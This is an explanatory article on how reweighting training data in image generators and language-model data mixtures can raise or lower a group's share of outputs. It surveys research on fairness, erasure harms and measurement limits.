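# Reweighting training data in generative models: how one method can amplify or erase minority groups

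## How a generator learns group proportions

A generator, or generative model, is a computer program that produces new images, text or other data resembling its training data. Examples include image generators such as Stable Diffusion and the language models behind chatbots. Their training sets contain some kinds of people, places and styles far more often than others, and their outputs tend to show the same imbalances. One remedy is reweighting, in which a developer makes some training examples count more and others less so that a rare group appears more often in the output.

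Reweighting can make a group appear more often, but with different weights, the same code and formula can make it appear less often or hardly at all. This makes reweighting a dual-use method, one that can serve both beneficial and harmful purposes, as some developers of related methods warn in their papers.

### Fitting the training data

A generative model is trained using a loss, a number that measures how badly the model does on one example. *Fair Generative Modeling via Weak Supervision* (Choi, Grover and colleagues, 2020) describes the general scheme, in which training adjusts the model's parameters to lower the average loss over the dataset. This brings the distribution of the model's outputs close to that of the data.

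A small calculation shows why group proportions carry over. Suppose that a group's share of the training data is p and that the generator gives the group a share s of its outputs. A common loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to an example. The part of the average loss that depends on s is then

−p log s − (1 − p) log(1 − s),

which is lowest when s equals p. For p = 10% it comes to 0.33 at s = 10%, 0.47 at s = 1% and 0.69 at s = 50%. By this measure an even split is a worse fit than dropping the group almost entirely. Quality suffers as well as quantity: a group that supplies a tenth of the examples also supplies only about a tenth of the average, so a model that cannot fit everything gains more from improving on the majority, as Choi and colleagues point out.

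Generative adversarial networks, or GANs, reach a similar result by training two networks against each other. The generator turns random numbers into images. The discriminator receives a mixture of real and generated images and estimates the probability that each is real. Training alternates between improving the discriminator's ability to tell the two kinds apart and improving the generator's ability to produce images that the discriminator rates as real. The discriminator's estimates depend on how common a group is among the real and generated images. If one real face in ten belongs to a group but only one generated face in a hundred does, an ideal discriminator that sees equal numbers of real and generated faces will give a face from that group a 91% probability of being real. Training then pushes the generator to produce more such faces until the two shares match.

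Most current image generators use diffusion models, which create images by removing noise. During training, the program adds random noise to real images in steps until nothing of the picture remains, and a network learns to predict the noise. To make a new image, the program starts from pure noise and repeatedly removes a little of the noise the network predicts. The original method needed about a thousand steps, and later ones can use as few as 20, according to *How I Met Your Bias* (Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues, 2025). Early in this process, many different images are still possible. The network's best prediction is an average over all of them, in which common kinds of image weigh more than rare ones, so the process produces each kind about as often as it appeared in the training data.

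### Do the shares really match?

In simple tests, generators nearly reproduce the group proportions in their training data. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales*, trained a diffusion model on handwritten digits in two colours, with red making up between 20% and 80% of a digit's examples. The colours stood in for gender and the digits for occupations. The generated shares differed from the training shares by about 2 percentage points. The gap widened when the researchers turned up guidance, a setting that ties outputs more closely to the prompt. In *Deeper Diffusion Models Amplify Bias* (2025), a basic model also came close to the proportions of its training data, but deeper models enlarged the majority's lead.

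For large models trained on web data, the link is looser but still strong. Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, labelled nearly 200 million people pictured in LAION-400M, a public collection of captioned web images. They then used two early versions of Stable Diffusion to generate images for about 3,700 words for social roles and traits, with 100 images per word from each version. For each word, they compared the share of women in the generated images with the share of women in the dataset images whose captions contain that word. A linear fit to the dataset shares accounted for about 64% of the variation in the generated shares. Their test for race was inconclusive because too few captions concerned people who were not white.

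Much of the work on "bias amplification" compares a model's output with real-world statistics instead of its training data. Roos and colleagues caution that the term presupposes a baseline, and that such a comparison cannot show whether a model exaggerated its training data or merely copied it. For example, *Newer Is Not Fairer* (Gupta and Brown, 2026) analyzed 8,000 images of 20 occupations, generated with four generations of Stable Diffusion. Men made up 76.4% of the images. Women were 1–18% of the scientists, depending on the model, compared with 48% in the matching US workforce category. These figures show a gap between the images and the workforce, but not where it arose.

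Those four models all date from before 2025, but newer models can be skewed too. Kim and colleagues tested FLUX.2 on 33 occupations. At the guidance setting that gave the most lopsided results for each occupation, an average of 94% of the images showed the same gender.

All these counts depend on an attribute classifier, a separate model that labels outputs by group. It assigns these labels by appearance, not identity, and its reliability varies with the attribute. Gupta and Brown's classifier agreed with a single human reviewer on 48 of 50 images. Girrbach and colleagues checked theirs on 648 images and found that it never confused men with women, but its agreement with human annotators on race and ethnicity was only 0.64, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Agreement between two humans was hardly higher, at 0.65.

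Errors of this size matter most for very rare groups. If a group's true share is 1.2% and the classifier mislabels 4% of images in the group and 4% of those outside it, the measured share is about 5%. A group that has nearly disappeared then appears about four times as common as it is.

### Reweighting and the share formula

Reweighting multiplies each example's loss by an importance weight. On average, this has the same effect as repeating the example. An example with loss 2 and weight 3 adds 6 to the total, as do three copies with weight 1. *Why resampling outperforms reweighting for correcting sampling bias with stochastic gradients* (An, Ying and Zhu, 2020) gives the general form. If a group has share f in the data and should have share a, each of its examples gets the weight a/f. The loss and the average adjustment to the model are then the same as if the dataset had been resampled to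 give the group share a.

Training is less steady with reweighting than with resampling because the model learns from small random batches. A heavily weighted example appears in few batches but changes the model a lot each time, whereas resampling spreads its influence over more frequent, smaller updates. In one of An and colleagues' toy problems, the data held two groups at 90% and 10%, and the target proportions were 40% and 60%. Starting near the best solution, reweighted training soon drifted to a worse one, while resampled training stayed near the best.

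The effect on output shares follows from the earlier calculation. Let w be the relative weight, meaning the weight of a group's examples divided by the weight of everyone else's. The group's term in the average loss becomes −pw log s, and the minimum moves to

s = pw / (pw + 1 − p).

Reweighting multiplies a group's odds (its share divided by the rest) by w. For a group with a 10% share of the data, w = 9 gives a new share of 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.9), or 50%. The same calculation with w = 1/9 gives 0.011 / (0.011 + 0.9), or about 1.2%.

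| Relative weight w | Output share if p = 10% | Output share if p = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 50% | 8.3% |
| 3 | 25% | 2.9% |
| 1 (unmodified) | 10% | 1% |
| 1/3 | 3.6% | 0.3% |
| 1/9 | 1.2% | 0.1% |
| 0 | 0% | 0% |

Amplification means raising a group's share of the outputs above what the unmodified model would give, and suppression means lowering it. Erasure is suppression to the point where the group almost never appears. The target distribution is the set of proportions the weights are meant to produce, and someone has to choose it. Kim and colleagues note that some researchers consider the data's own proportions fair, while others favor an equal split.

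The idealised formula assumes that the generator fits the weighted data exactly and that every member of a group gets the same weight. In practice, a classifier often estimates a separate weight for each example. A large weight also doesn't add new examples, so a group with 100 photographs still has only 100 at w = 9, however often training reuses them.

These limits affect amplification more than suppression. In An and colleagues' expression for the noise in training, the term for a group with share f of the data and target share a has the coefficient a²/f under reweighting and a under resampling. Raising a group from 10% to 50% gives a coefficient of 2.5 under reweighting, five times the 0.5 under resampling. Reducing it from 10% to 1.2% gives 0.0015 under reweighting and 0.012 under resampling, while the majority's coefficient hardly changes, so most of the instability that can spoil a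 correction disappears.

### Two meanings of "minority"

Technical papers often use "minority" for anything rare, whether or not it concerns people. *RAIGen* (Sreelatha, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for finding rare features in image generators. It defines a minority attribute as one that a model produces, for a given prompt, about as rarely as its least frequent alternative, or more rarely. Its examples of attributes include a rural background and a dark skin tone. The definition depends on the prompt, so women can be a minority among generated doctors without being one in the population. It also excludes any attribute with probability zero, so a group the model never produces does not count as a minority.

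In the social sense, a minority is a group of people, usually one with less power or standing than others. This often differs from the statistical sense. CelebA, a widely used set of celebrity photographs, is 58% female, so men are its statistical minority, and blond men make up less than 1% of it. If a method makes a generator produce more blond men, that shows it can find rare examples, but not that it would help a marginalised group. That depends partly on how the group is distributed in the data.

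Social groups also have no fixed boundaries. *Towards Intersectionality in Machine Learning* (Wang, Ramaswamy and Russakovsky, 2022), a study of classifiers, uses the example of the US category "Asian Pacific Islander", which covers Hmong, Cambodian, Japanese and many other people. Under the share formula, a single weight for the whole category leaves the proportions inside it unchanged. If Hmong people were 2% of the category before reweighting, they would still be 2% afterwards, however large the category had become. Wang and colleagues worry about letting an algorithm learn finer weights by itself, because the model would then determine which individuals to over- or undervalue.

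### What is at stake when a group disappears

When a social group disappears from generated images, researchers call it a representational harm, which they distinguish from harms such as being denied a job or a loan. Losing a rural background, by comparison, mostly reduces variety. In *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory*, Corvi, Washington and colleagues (2025) argue that representational harm lies in entrenching social hierarchies, the arrangements that give some groups more status, resources and opportunities than others. They distinguish stereotyping, demeaning and erasure, and they count an output as erasure when it presents a hierarchy as simpler than it is, for instance by denying that bisexual people exist.

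*On Defining Erasure Harms for NLP* (Liu, Goel and colleagues, 2026) argues that absence alone does not prove erasure. Anyone claiming erasure must also name a better alternative output, one that gives the target more emphasis and does less to reproduce an unjust pattern, and specify the knowledge the output should reflect. For example, a translation does not erase a person's nationality if the original never mentioned it. Gupta and Brown's example of scientists fits these requirements well. The relevant knowledge is the workforce figures, the better alternative is a set of pictures with more women, and the unjust pattern is the long habit of treating science as men's work. Liu and colleagues explain that erasure can deny a group's existence and history and so cast its members as unworthy of moral or political concern.

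Counting how often each group appears will not detect every case of erasure. In *From Fair Representation to Just Recognition in Generative AI*, Engelmann and Susser (2026) use "erasure" for depicting a group with the symbols of a dominant one, as distinct from leaving the group out entirely. They also doubt that accuracy can serve as the standard, because groups change and disagree about themselves, nobody has clear authority to decide what counts as a faithful depiction, and even a faithful depiction can help keep a group subordinate. In their view, depictions should be judged by whether they let people take part in society as equals. If they are right, matching the census is a defensible choice of target distribution but not a neutral one. Their argument is philosophical and does not measure how generated images affect viewers.

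In *Risks of Cultural Erasure in Large Language Models*, Qadri, Davani and colleagues (2025) asked a language model 280 times for a city to visit, each time naming an interest such as art or museums. Eight of the world's 22 sub-regions never came up, among them Western, Eastern and Central Africa. Every recommendation in Northern Europe was London. Zero in 280 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1%, but even at that rate, a traveller who asked once or twice would be very unlikely to see the region recommended. Qadri and colleagues call such invisibility "symbolic annihilation", a term they borrow from the media scholar Gaye Tuchman.

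Later work documents the subtler kind of loss. *When AI Writes, Whose Voice Remains?* (2026) found that language models removed an average of 10.26% of the cultural markers from texts in different varieties of English, across 22,350 outputs. They removed forms of politeness and respect at 1.9 times the rate of vocabulary, often while preserving the text's meaning. In *Going PLACES* (2026), participants in the Global South probed image generators for failures. The most common was an inability to draw culturally significant objects, which the models often replaced with the nearest Western equivalent. A classifier that counts faces would not detect this error. *Position* (2026) lists as an open problem how to predict, before a model's release, which cultures and communities it will distort or leave out.

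## Weighting training data toward a reference dataset

To use the share formula, a developer has to know which examples belong to the group. Few large datasets record this, and automatic labels contain errors. The method that Choi and colleagues published in 2020 needs no such labels. It uses a reference dataset, which can be much smaller than the training dataset and has the proportions the developer wants the generator to copy. Choi and colleagues reasoned that web data are plentiful but skewed, while organisations such as the World Bank take care to collect representative data but cannot do so on a huge scale.

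### Weights from a classifier's odds

The developer first trains a classifier to predict which of the two datasets an image came from, and uses its output to weight each image in the large dataset. The developer then trains the generator on both datasets together.

The ideal weight for an image x is

w(x) = p_ref(x) / p_bias(x),

where p_ref(x) is the probability of the image under the reference distribution and p_bias(x) is its probability under the distribution of the large, biased dataset. An image that is three times as probable under the reference distribution gets a weight of 3. Statisticians call this importance sampling and have used it since the 1950s. On average, the weighted loss over the biased data equals the ordinary loss over data from the reference distribution, so a generator that minimises one also minimises the other.

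Nobody can calculate either probability for a photograph, but a classifier can estimate their ratio. If the classifier is trained on equal numbers of images from the two datasets and is as accurate as their overlap allows, the probability it assigns to an image coming from the reference dataset is c(x) = p_ref(x) / (p_ref(x) + p_bias(x)). The odds, c(x) / (1 − c(x)), then equal w(x). If c(x) is 75%, for example, the weight is 0.75 / 0.25, or 3. When the datasets differ in size, the odds must be multiplied by a constant to correct for this. Choi and colleagues instead balanced the classifier's training batches, because otherwise it tended to assign every image to the larger dataset.

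Grover, Song and colleagues had already taken weights from a classifier's odds in *Bias Correction of Learned Generative Models using Likelihood-Free Importance Weighting* (2019). They trained the classifier to tell real images from generated ones and used the weights to correct statistics computed from a finished generator's output. Choi and colleagues applied the weights during training instead. Images from the reference dataset keep a weight of 1, and each image from the biased dataset has its loss multiplied by its estimated w(x).

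The procedure labels each image only with the dataset it came from, but the weights still reflect group proportions. Choi and colleagues prove this under two assumptions: each group has the same distribution of images in both datasets, and no image could belong to more than one group. The ratio for an image then depends only on its group, and equals the group's share of the reference dataset divided by its share of the biased one, which is the a/f of the share formula. If men make up 10% of the biased dataset and half of the reference dataset, every photograph of a man gets a weight of 5.

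The first assumption is hard to meet. If the reference faces are also older or better lit, the classifier will learn those differences too, and the generator will shift towards older, better-lit faces. Choi and colleagues avoided this by taking both datasets from one collection. A developer whose reference data come from elsewhere may change the share of a group they hadn't considered.

### The fairness discrepancy

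To measure success, Choi and colleagues defined the fairness discrepancy. An attribute classifier estimates p(u|x), the probability that image x has the attributes u, such as a particular gender. The metric averages these estimates over the reference distribution and over the generator's output, and takes the distance between the two averages:

f = ‖ E_ref[p(u|x)] − E_gen[p(u|x)] ‖₂.

If the classifier assigns each image to one group, f is the straight-line distance between the reference dataset's group shares and the generator's. It is 0 when the shares match, and √(0.4² + 0.4²), or about 0.57, when the reference is split 50/50 and the generator produces a 90/10 split.

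Despite its name, the metric measures how closely a generator's group proportions match those of the reference dataset, whatever they are. If one group made up 99% of the reference dataset, a generator with the same 99/1 split would score a perfect 0, while one with an even split would score 0.69.

*Debias Anything* (d'Audiffret, Vladimirova and Franceschi, 2026) still uses the metric to evaluate a method that steers diffusion models during generation, and corrects it for the attribute classifier's known errors. On a set of celebrity faces, the method reduced the discrepancy for gender from 0.257 to 0.008. The researchers could not apply the correction to race because the dataset has no race labels to check the classifier against.

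### Results on CelebA

Choi and colleagues tested their method on CelebA with BigGAN, then an advanced generative adversarial network. The results are now mainly of historical interest. CelebA labels each face with 40 attributes, and the researchers used these labels only to build the datasets and measure the results. In the first test, the biased dataset was 90% female and the reference dataset was evenly split. In the second, the biased dataset was 80% female. The third test combined gender with whether the person had black hair. Women with black hair made up 6.3% of the biased dataset and men with black hair 8.5%, while all four combinations were equally common in the reference dataset. The reference dataset was 10%, 25%, 50% or 100% as large as the biased one.

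They compared reweighting with two other ways of training on the combined data. One gave every image the same weight. The other, conditional training, gave the generator a label for each image's source dataset during training, then used the reference dataset's label to generate images.

| Biased dataset | Discrepancy compared with equal weighting | Discrepancy compared with conditional training |
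|---|---|---|
| 90% female | 49.3% lower | 25.0% lower |
| 80% female | 23.9% lower | 12.2% lower |
| Gender and black hair | 32.5% lower | 4.4% lower |

These figures are averages over the four reference sizes. In a sample of 100 faces from the first test, the attribute classifier labeled 52 as women and 48 as men after reweighting, compared with 67 and 33 in a sample from a model trained on equally weighted data. The two-attribute test was less even, with 37 of 100 sampled faces being women without black hair and each of the other three combinations accounting for 20 to 22.

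Training on the reference dataset alone produced no recognisable images. The generator therefore needed the biased dataset to learn what faces look like, while the reference dataset determined how often each kind of face should appear.

The classifier that supplied the weights performed close to the theoretical limit. In the 90% test, its loss was 0.605, compared with 0.591 for an ideal classifier and 0.693 for guessing. Even an ideal classifier does not do much better than guessing because most faces could plausibly have come from either dataset, so the weights come from small differences in probability.

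Choi and colleagues caution that their attribute classifier may have blind spots, especially on generated images, although it was accurate on real photographs (98% for gender, about 88% for the four combinations). They recommend checks by human evaluators. They also point out that balancing the groups can reduce variety within them, since the additional men in the output all derive from the same few photographs.

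Their third caveat concerns the usual measure of image quality, the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares statistical features of generated and real images. A lower score is better. Choi and colleagues computed FID against a balanced set of faces, but they warn that a model trained on more data with little or no correction can still score better, because correction slightly reduces image quality. A developer who chose between models by FID alone might therefore discard the fairer one.

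### Swapping the reference

The method does not require the reference dataset to be more balanced than the biased one. For example, one could apply the same steps to a large dataset with a 90/10 split between a majority and a minority, using two different references.

| | 50/50 reference | 99/1 reference |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier's probability of "reference" for a majority image | 36% | 52% |
| Classifier's probability of "reference" for a minority image | 83% | 9% |
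| Weight of a majority image | 0.56 | 1.1 |
| Weight of a minority image | 5 | 0.1 |
| Minority share of the output | 50% | 1% |

Each group's weight is its share of the reference dataset divided by its share of the training data. For the majority and minority respectively, the weights are 0.5/0.9 and 0.5/0.1 with the 50/50 reference, and 0.99/0.9 and 0.01/0.1 with the 99/1 reference. With the 99/1 reference, the minority contributes 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.01, to the weighted data and the majority contributes 0.9 × 1.1, or 0.99. The classifier, loss and training procedure are identical in the two cases, so only the choice of reference decides whether the method amplifies or suppresses the minority. The mathematics does not determine which reference is fair.

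This kind of suppression can be unintentional. A developer might choose photographs for a reference dataset because they are sharp and well composed, without checking how often each group appears in them. If a group is rarer in the reference dataset than in the main dataset, the weights will reduce its share. OpenAI used the same technique for its image generator DALL·E 2 to offset the effects of its own data filters.

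Grover and colleagues describe two adjustments that can also either amplify or shrink a minority group. The first, flattening, raises every weight to a power α. Setting α = 0 makes every weight 1, which leaves the data unchanged, and α = 1 applies the full correction. Choi and colleagues tried values of 0.5, 1 and 1.5. In the example with the 50/50 reference, counting only the weighted data, these would give the minority 25%, 50% and 75% of the output, so α = 1.5 overshoots the 50% target. With the 99/1 reference, α = 1.5 would reduce the minority to about 0.3%.

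The second adjustment, clipping, sets a minimum weight to keep a few generated images from receiving almost none. It would also limit suppression. With a minimum of 0.5, the minority in the 99/1 example would keep about 5% of the output instead of 1%. This is a weak safeguard because whoever chooses the reference also chooses the minimum.

### When the classifier is too certain

The method depends on good estimates of the ratio, which are hard to obtain when the two datasets differ greatly or the reference dataset is small. Choi, Liao and Ermon (2021), in *Featurized Density Ratio Estimation*, explain the problem with two bell curves, one centred on m and the other on −m. If m is large, nearly all samples from the first curve are positive and nearly all from the second are negative. A classifier can then separate the samples without error, and it can keep lowering its loss by becoming more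 certain. Its odds approach infinity or zero, although the true ratio at any point x is finite, e^(2mx). The number of samples needed to prevent this grows exponentially with m².

Their remedy is to pass both datasets through a reversible network that brings them closer together before they reach the classifier. Because the network is reversible, the ratio stays the same. In one test on images of handwritten digits, they wanted a generator to produce zeros and sevens rather than ones and twos. When the two sets were equally large, 72% of the generated images showed the wanted digits without weights, 75% with ordinary weights and 86% with the improved weights. The choice of digits was arbitrary, and the weights worked as well for it as they would have for a fairness goal.

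Diffusion models offer another solution, since their training already adds noise to images. Kim, Na and colleagues (2024), in *Training Unbiased Diffusion Models from Biased Dataset*, first applied fixed weights to a diffusion model and found the classifier badly overconfident. In one test, the biased dataset had 40,000 faces, 80% of them female, and the reference dataset had 5,000 faces drawn from a balanced collection. If the two differed only in gender, the correct weights would be about 0.6 for women and 2.5 for men. The classifier instead gave more than three quarters of the biased images a weight below 0.01, so the generator learned almost nothing from those images and had little more than the reference dataset to learn from.

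Their version trains the classifier on noisy images and gives it each image's noise level. Noise blurs the differences between the datasets, so the classifier can no longer recognise individual reference images and its odds become less extreme. At the highest noise levels, nearly all weights are close to 1. In a two-dimensional example with training data split 90/10 and a reference dataset split evenly, the total error in the weights across all noise levels was 39.1% of the error with fixed weights.

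The new weights require a change to the loss, which for a clean image x₀ and its noisy version x_t becomes

w_t(x_t) · ‖ s(x_t) − ∇log p(x_t|x₀) − ∇log w_t(x_t) ‖².

Here s(x_t) is the network's output, which gives the direction in which to change the noisy image to make it more probable. The second term is the usual training target. The third is a correction toward images more typical of the reference dataset.

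This correction accounts for most of the improvement. The network predicts an average over the clean images that could have produced a noisy one, and weighting the clean images changes that average. Weighting the noisy image only makes errors on it count more in training, and the best prediction is still the one for the biased data. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of ten kinds of animals and vehicles, with a reference dataset 5% of the size of the biased one, FID was 12.99 without any adjustment, 13.27 with the new weights alone, 11.62 with the correction alone and 11.51 with both. Fixed weights did worse than no weights, at 15.79.

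Kim, Na and colleagues kept CelebA's existing imbalance and used a reference dataset of 8,140 images from a balanced collection. The table shows each group's share of the generated images. The discrepancy column uses the formula given earlier, with a target of 25% for each group.

| Training method | Women, other hair | Men, other hair | Women, black hair | Men, black hair | Discrepancy | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
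| Unweighted | 42.8% | 30.0% | 13.0% | 14.2% | 0.25 | 3.55 |
| Fixed weights | 34.6% | 29.7% | 17.1% | 18.6% | 0.15 | 2.43 |
| Noise-dependent weights and correction | 31.0% | 27.8% | 20.1% | 21.1% | 0.09 | 2.40 |
| Reference dataset only | 28.0% | 29.8% | 19.3% | 22.9% | 0.08 | 2.82 |

The noise-dependent method removed more than half of the imbalance and had the best quality score, barely ahead of fixed weights. Training on the reference dataset alone came slightly closer to an even split, so for a diffusion model with 8,000 good reference images, adding the biased dataset mainly improves quality. In the CIFAR-10 test, which had only 500 reference images, training on them alone produced many near-identical pictures.

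Given the same random noise, the corrected model generated men's faces in some cases where the uncorrected model generated women's. The correction would instead produce more women's faces if the reference dataset contained fewer men than the biased one, because the loss has no term for balance.

They also fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on about 50 reference images for the prompt "nurse". Their samples from the original model showed only women, while the fine-tuned model also produced a male nurse. They show sample images but don't report the proportions of men and women, so the experiment shows that the method can run on a text-to-image model but doesn't measure how well it controls the model's output.

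### Successors for image generators

A later paper, *Ambient Diffusion Omni* (2025), builds on the observation that differences between datasets fade as noise increases. It trains on flawed images, such as blurred ones, at high noise levels, where the flaws matter less. The same approach may be riskier for group shares. According to d'Audiffret and colleagues, a diffusion model settles an attribute such as gender early in generation, when the image is still very noisy. A skewed dataset could therefore distort group shares at the same noise levels where blurred images do little harm.

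*Overcoming Spurious Correlations in Conditional Diffusion Models via Doubly Robust Target Correction* (2026) addresses a related problem, in which a label and some other feature occur together too often in the training data. It weights each example by the label's overall probability divided by the label's probability given the other feature, so unusual combinations count more. The method combines these weights with the predictions of an already trained model, so that it depends less on either being right. Weighting alone is one of the baselines. The experiments include small synthetic datasets and provide little evidence about photographs of people.

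Much of the newer research applies a target during generation instead of changing how the model is trained. *FairGen* (2025) steers an existing model towards a chosen distribution of attributes. *Efficient Weighted Sampling via Score-based Generative Models* (2025) uses a weight function in its CelebA experiment to make a chosen class more probable without retraining the model. Users can still choose the target. D'Audiffret and colleagues compare 14 debiasing methods, including their own, and list 12 as accepting any target proportion. They warn in their ethics statement that "the mechanism that sets a proportion to one half can set it to zero".

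### Domain weights for language models

Developers of language models face a similar choice when they combine sources of text. The training data come from several domains, such as web pages, computer code and academic papers, and each domain k gets a weight w_k. The weights are zero or more and add up to 1. Yuan, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing the Potential of Optimizing Data Mixtures via Bayesian Domain Reweighting*, write the resulting distribution of training text as

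p_w(x) = Σ w_k p(x|D_k),

where p(x|D_k) is the distribution of text within domain k. This is resampling by source: a domain with a weight of 0.2 supplies a fifth of the training text, however large or small it is.

Early developers set these weights by judgement. DoReMi, an automatic method from 2023, first trains a small reference model for comparison. It then trains a second small model and repeatedly raises the weight of domains where that model's loss most exceeds the reference model's. The final weights, averaged over the whole run, can then set the data mixture for a larger model.

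DoReMi's rule offers some protection to neglected sources, because a domain gains weight when the model has a higher loss on it than the reference model does. But if the reference model also handles a domain badly, the difference between the two losses is small and the domain gains little weight.

The method also requires three times the total computation, according to *DomainPilot* (2026), which notes that researchers have demonstrated it only on 30 billion tokens (word fragments), far fewer than commercial models use. Yuan and colleagues show that its weights swing widely during training, because a language model usually sees each text only once and the losses are noisy.

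Other methods run small trials with different mixtures, fit a function that predicts the loss on a validation set (text held back for testing), and choose the mixture with the lowest predicted loss. Yuan and colleagues found that such predictions can fail at larger scale. With ten times as much data, the ranking of some domains reversed. Their method treats the weights as uncertain and learns a probability distribution over them, which makes the weights settle faster. On the Pile, a large public collection of text, it matched the average accuracy of RegMix, a leading trial-based method, with 0.8% of the training compute.

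In these newer methods, the validation set serves as the reference dataset. The stated aim is good performance on the "target validation distribution", and a domain that does not help with it can lose nearly all its weight. *Domain Mixture Design via Log-Likelihood Differences for Aligning Language Models* (2026) instead uses another model as the target and chooses fixed domain weights that move a language model towards it. If the target model handles some variety of language poorly, the model trained on the chosen mixture could have the same weakness.

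Domain weights apply to sources of text rather than social groups, so they affect people indirectly. Suppose a minority language makes up 20% of the text in one domain and appears nowhere else. If the domain has a weight of 5%, the language makes up 1% of the training text. Cutting the weight to 0.5% reduces that share to 0.1%, and results on a validation set with no text in the language would not show the effect on it.

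## Scores that find underrepresented samples without labels

Choi and colleagues' method needs a reference dataset, and domain weights need data already divided by source. Another approach scores each training image by how poorly the generator reproduces images like it, then trains more on the images with high scores. Nobody has to label groups or choose a target distribution. But someone could also use the same scores to remove rare images, as the developers of one such method warn.

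### Why GANs drop rare images

In *Inclusive GAN*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2020) treated the loss of minorities as a problem of coverage. Training a GAN makes each generated image resemble some real image, but does not ensure that each real image has a generated counterpart. The generator's images can pass the discriminator even if they show only common kinds of face and never the rare ones, a failure known as mode collapse. To measure it, Yu and colleagues searched for the closest match that StyleGAN2, then a leading GAN, could produce for each of a set of CelebA photographs. Attributes with few or very varied examples had the worst matches. A measure combining rarity and variety had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the matching error.

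Their remedy adds a term to the loss that reverses the comparison. For each real image, the program finds the nearest of many generated images and adjusts the generator to bring it closer. A developer can also apply this term to a chosen subgroup. Recall measures how much of the real images' variety a generator reproduces. For bald people, who make up 2% of the photographs, recall was 0.42 with StyleGAN2, 0.67 with the general method and 0.81 with a version aimed at them.

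That last version needs labels for the subgroup. A developer could choose the majority as the subgroup instead, but the minority would lose only the extra help, because the ordinary GAN loss still covers the whole dataset. Reversing this method should therefore harm the minority less than reversing the weights in a reweighting scheme.

### A score from the discriminator

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Diagnosing GAN*, removed the need to name a group. Their method starts from the log density ratio, the logarithm of the discriminator's odds that an image x is real, where D(x) is the probability it assigns:

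LDR(x) = log( D(x) / (1 − D(x)) ).

For an ideal discriminator, this equals log( p_data(x) / p_gen(x) ), where p_data(x) is the probability of the image in the training data and p_gen(x) is its probability in the generator's output. A positive value means that the generator produces such images too rarely, and a negative value means that it produces them too often. In the earlier example, an ideal discriminator rated the underproduced faces 91% likely to be real, which gives a log density ratio of 2.3. Choi and colleagues computed their weights from the same kind of odds, but they compared two datasets instead of real and generated images.

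A single reading of the ratio is unreliable because both networks keep changing. In an appendix, Lee and colleagues show that it fluctuates widely for the same image, even late in training. They therefore record the ratio every 100 steps and use the mean and variance of the last 50 readings.

A high mean indicates that the generator keeps missing an image. In a test with 25 clusters of points, the clusters that the generator had dropped had the highest means. A high variance tends to indicate a rare feature. The discriminator's output is a weighted sum of an image's features, and only a few examples help determine the weight of a rare feature, so the output varies more for images with that feature. Lee and colleagues support this with an approximate derivation and toy data. In a set of handwritten digits that was 90% red and 10% green, the average variance was 0.077 for red digits and 0.186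 for green ones.

The discrepancy score combines the two:

s(x) = mean of LDR(x) + k · √(variance of LDR(x)).

The constant k sets the weight of the variance. Lee and colleagues chose it by trial for each dataset, using 0.3 for CIFAR-10 and 5 for CelebA.

The GAN learns normally for the first 80% of training. After that, the program draws each training image with a probability proportional to its score. It raises very low scores to a small minimum and caps the highest at 50 times the lowest. With this cap, a group that makes up 1% of the data can supply at most (50 × 0.01) / (50 × 0.01 + 0.99), or 34%, of the training examples.

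This weighting distorts the generator's proportions, so a final rejection step moves them back towards those of the original data. A second discriminator, trained without the weights, estimates the density ratio p_data(x) / p_gen(x) for each generated image. The program is more likely to keep images with a higher ratio, so it discards more of the kinds the generator overproduces. The method tries to stop the generator from losing groups, but it does not correct any imbalance in the data. Rejection can only remove generated images, so it could not by itself bring back a group the generator had stopped producing.

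### What the method recovered

These GAN results are also mainly of historical interest now. The method worked most clearly on the coloured digits when only 1% were green. Lee and colleagues trained a separate network to compress and reconstruct generated images, then measured its error on real green digits. A high error suggests that the generated images contained no green digits to learn from. The error was 0.838 for the plain GAN and between 0.810 and 0.831 for four other methods, including Inclusive GAN. It was 0.224 for the new method, the only one that recovered the green digits. When 10% of the digits were green, the plain GAN already produced some, and the new method lowered the error only slightly, from 0.218 to 0.197.

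On CelebA the gains were smaller. The table shows averages over three runs.

| Attribute | Share of CelebA | Share of plain GAN's outputs | Share after correction | Average score with attribute | Average score without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hat | 4.846% | 2.307% | 3.595% | 3.651 | 2.164 |
| Bald | 2.244% | 0.678% | 0.836% | 2.938 | 2.221 |
| Eyeglasses | 6.512% | 3.300% | 4.053% | 2.783 | 2.200 |
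| Moustache | 4.155% | 0.157% | 0.228% | 2.699 | 2.218 |
| Double chin | 4.669% | 0.440% | 0.522% | 2.525 | 2.224 |
| Grey hair | 4.195% | 2.273% | 2.369% | 2.450 | 2.228 |
| Pale skin | 4.295% | 0.346% | 0.453% | 2.240 | 2.238 |

The plain GAN nearly erased some of these features. Moustaches were 26 times rarer in its outputs than in the photographs, and still 18 times rarer after correction. The result was best for hats, which rose from about half of their share in the data to about three quarters.

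The attribute classifiers may exaggerate the losses. Lee and colleagues required them to be at least 95% accurate, but a classifier that never detected a moustache would be almost 96% accurate on CelebA. With the plain GAN, recall was 0.39 for faces with moustaches, not far below the 0.44 for all faces. This also suggests that the classifier missed some moustaches, although recall may not be sensitive to such a small detail. The comparison between the plain and corrected models is more reliable because the same classifiers were applied to both.

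These attributes are not social groups in the usual sense, but in their appendix Lee and colleagues also tested the method on FFHQ, a set of Flickr portraits, using a classifier for race. Indian faces, 2.08% of the dataset, rose from 0.81% to 1.16% of the outputs. Middle Eastern faces, 4.04% of the dataset, rose from 3.18% to 3.49%, a change smaller than the variation between runs. Black faces, 4.80% of the dataset, did not gain, going from 3.00% to 2.99%.

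One possible reason is that the discriminator itself was skewed. Grissom, Lei and colleagues (2024) studied the discriminator of StyleGAN3, also trained on FFHQ, in *Examining Pathological Bias in a Generative Adversarial Network Discriminator*. The discriminator rated brighter images and lighter faces as more real. Of the 100 highest-rated faces, 74% were white and none were Black, while Black faces were the largest group among the 100 lowest-rated. Brightness explained only part of the difference. On a separate set of 1,043 labelled faces, the discriminator gave Black men with long hair the lowest ratings.

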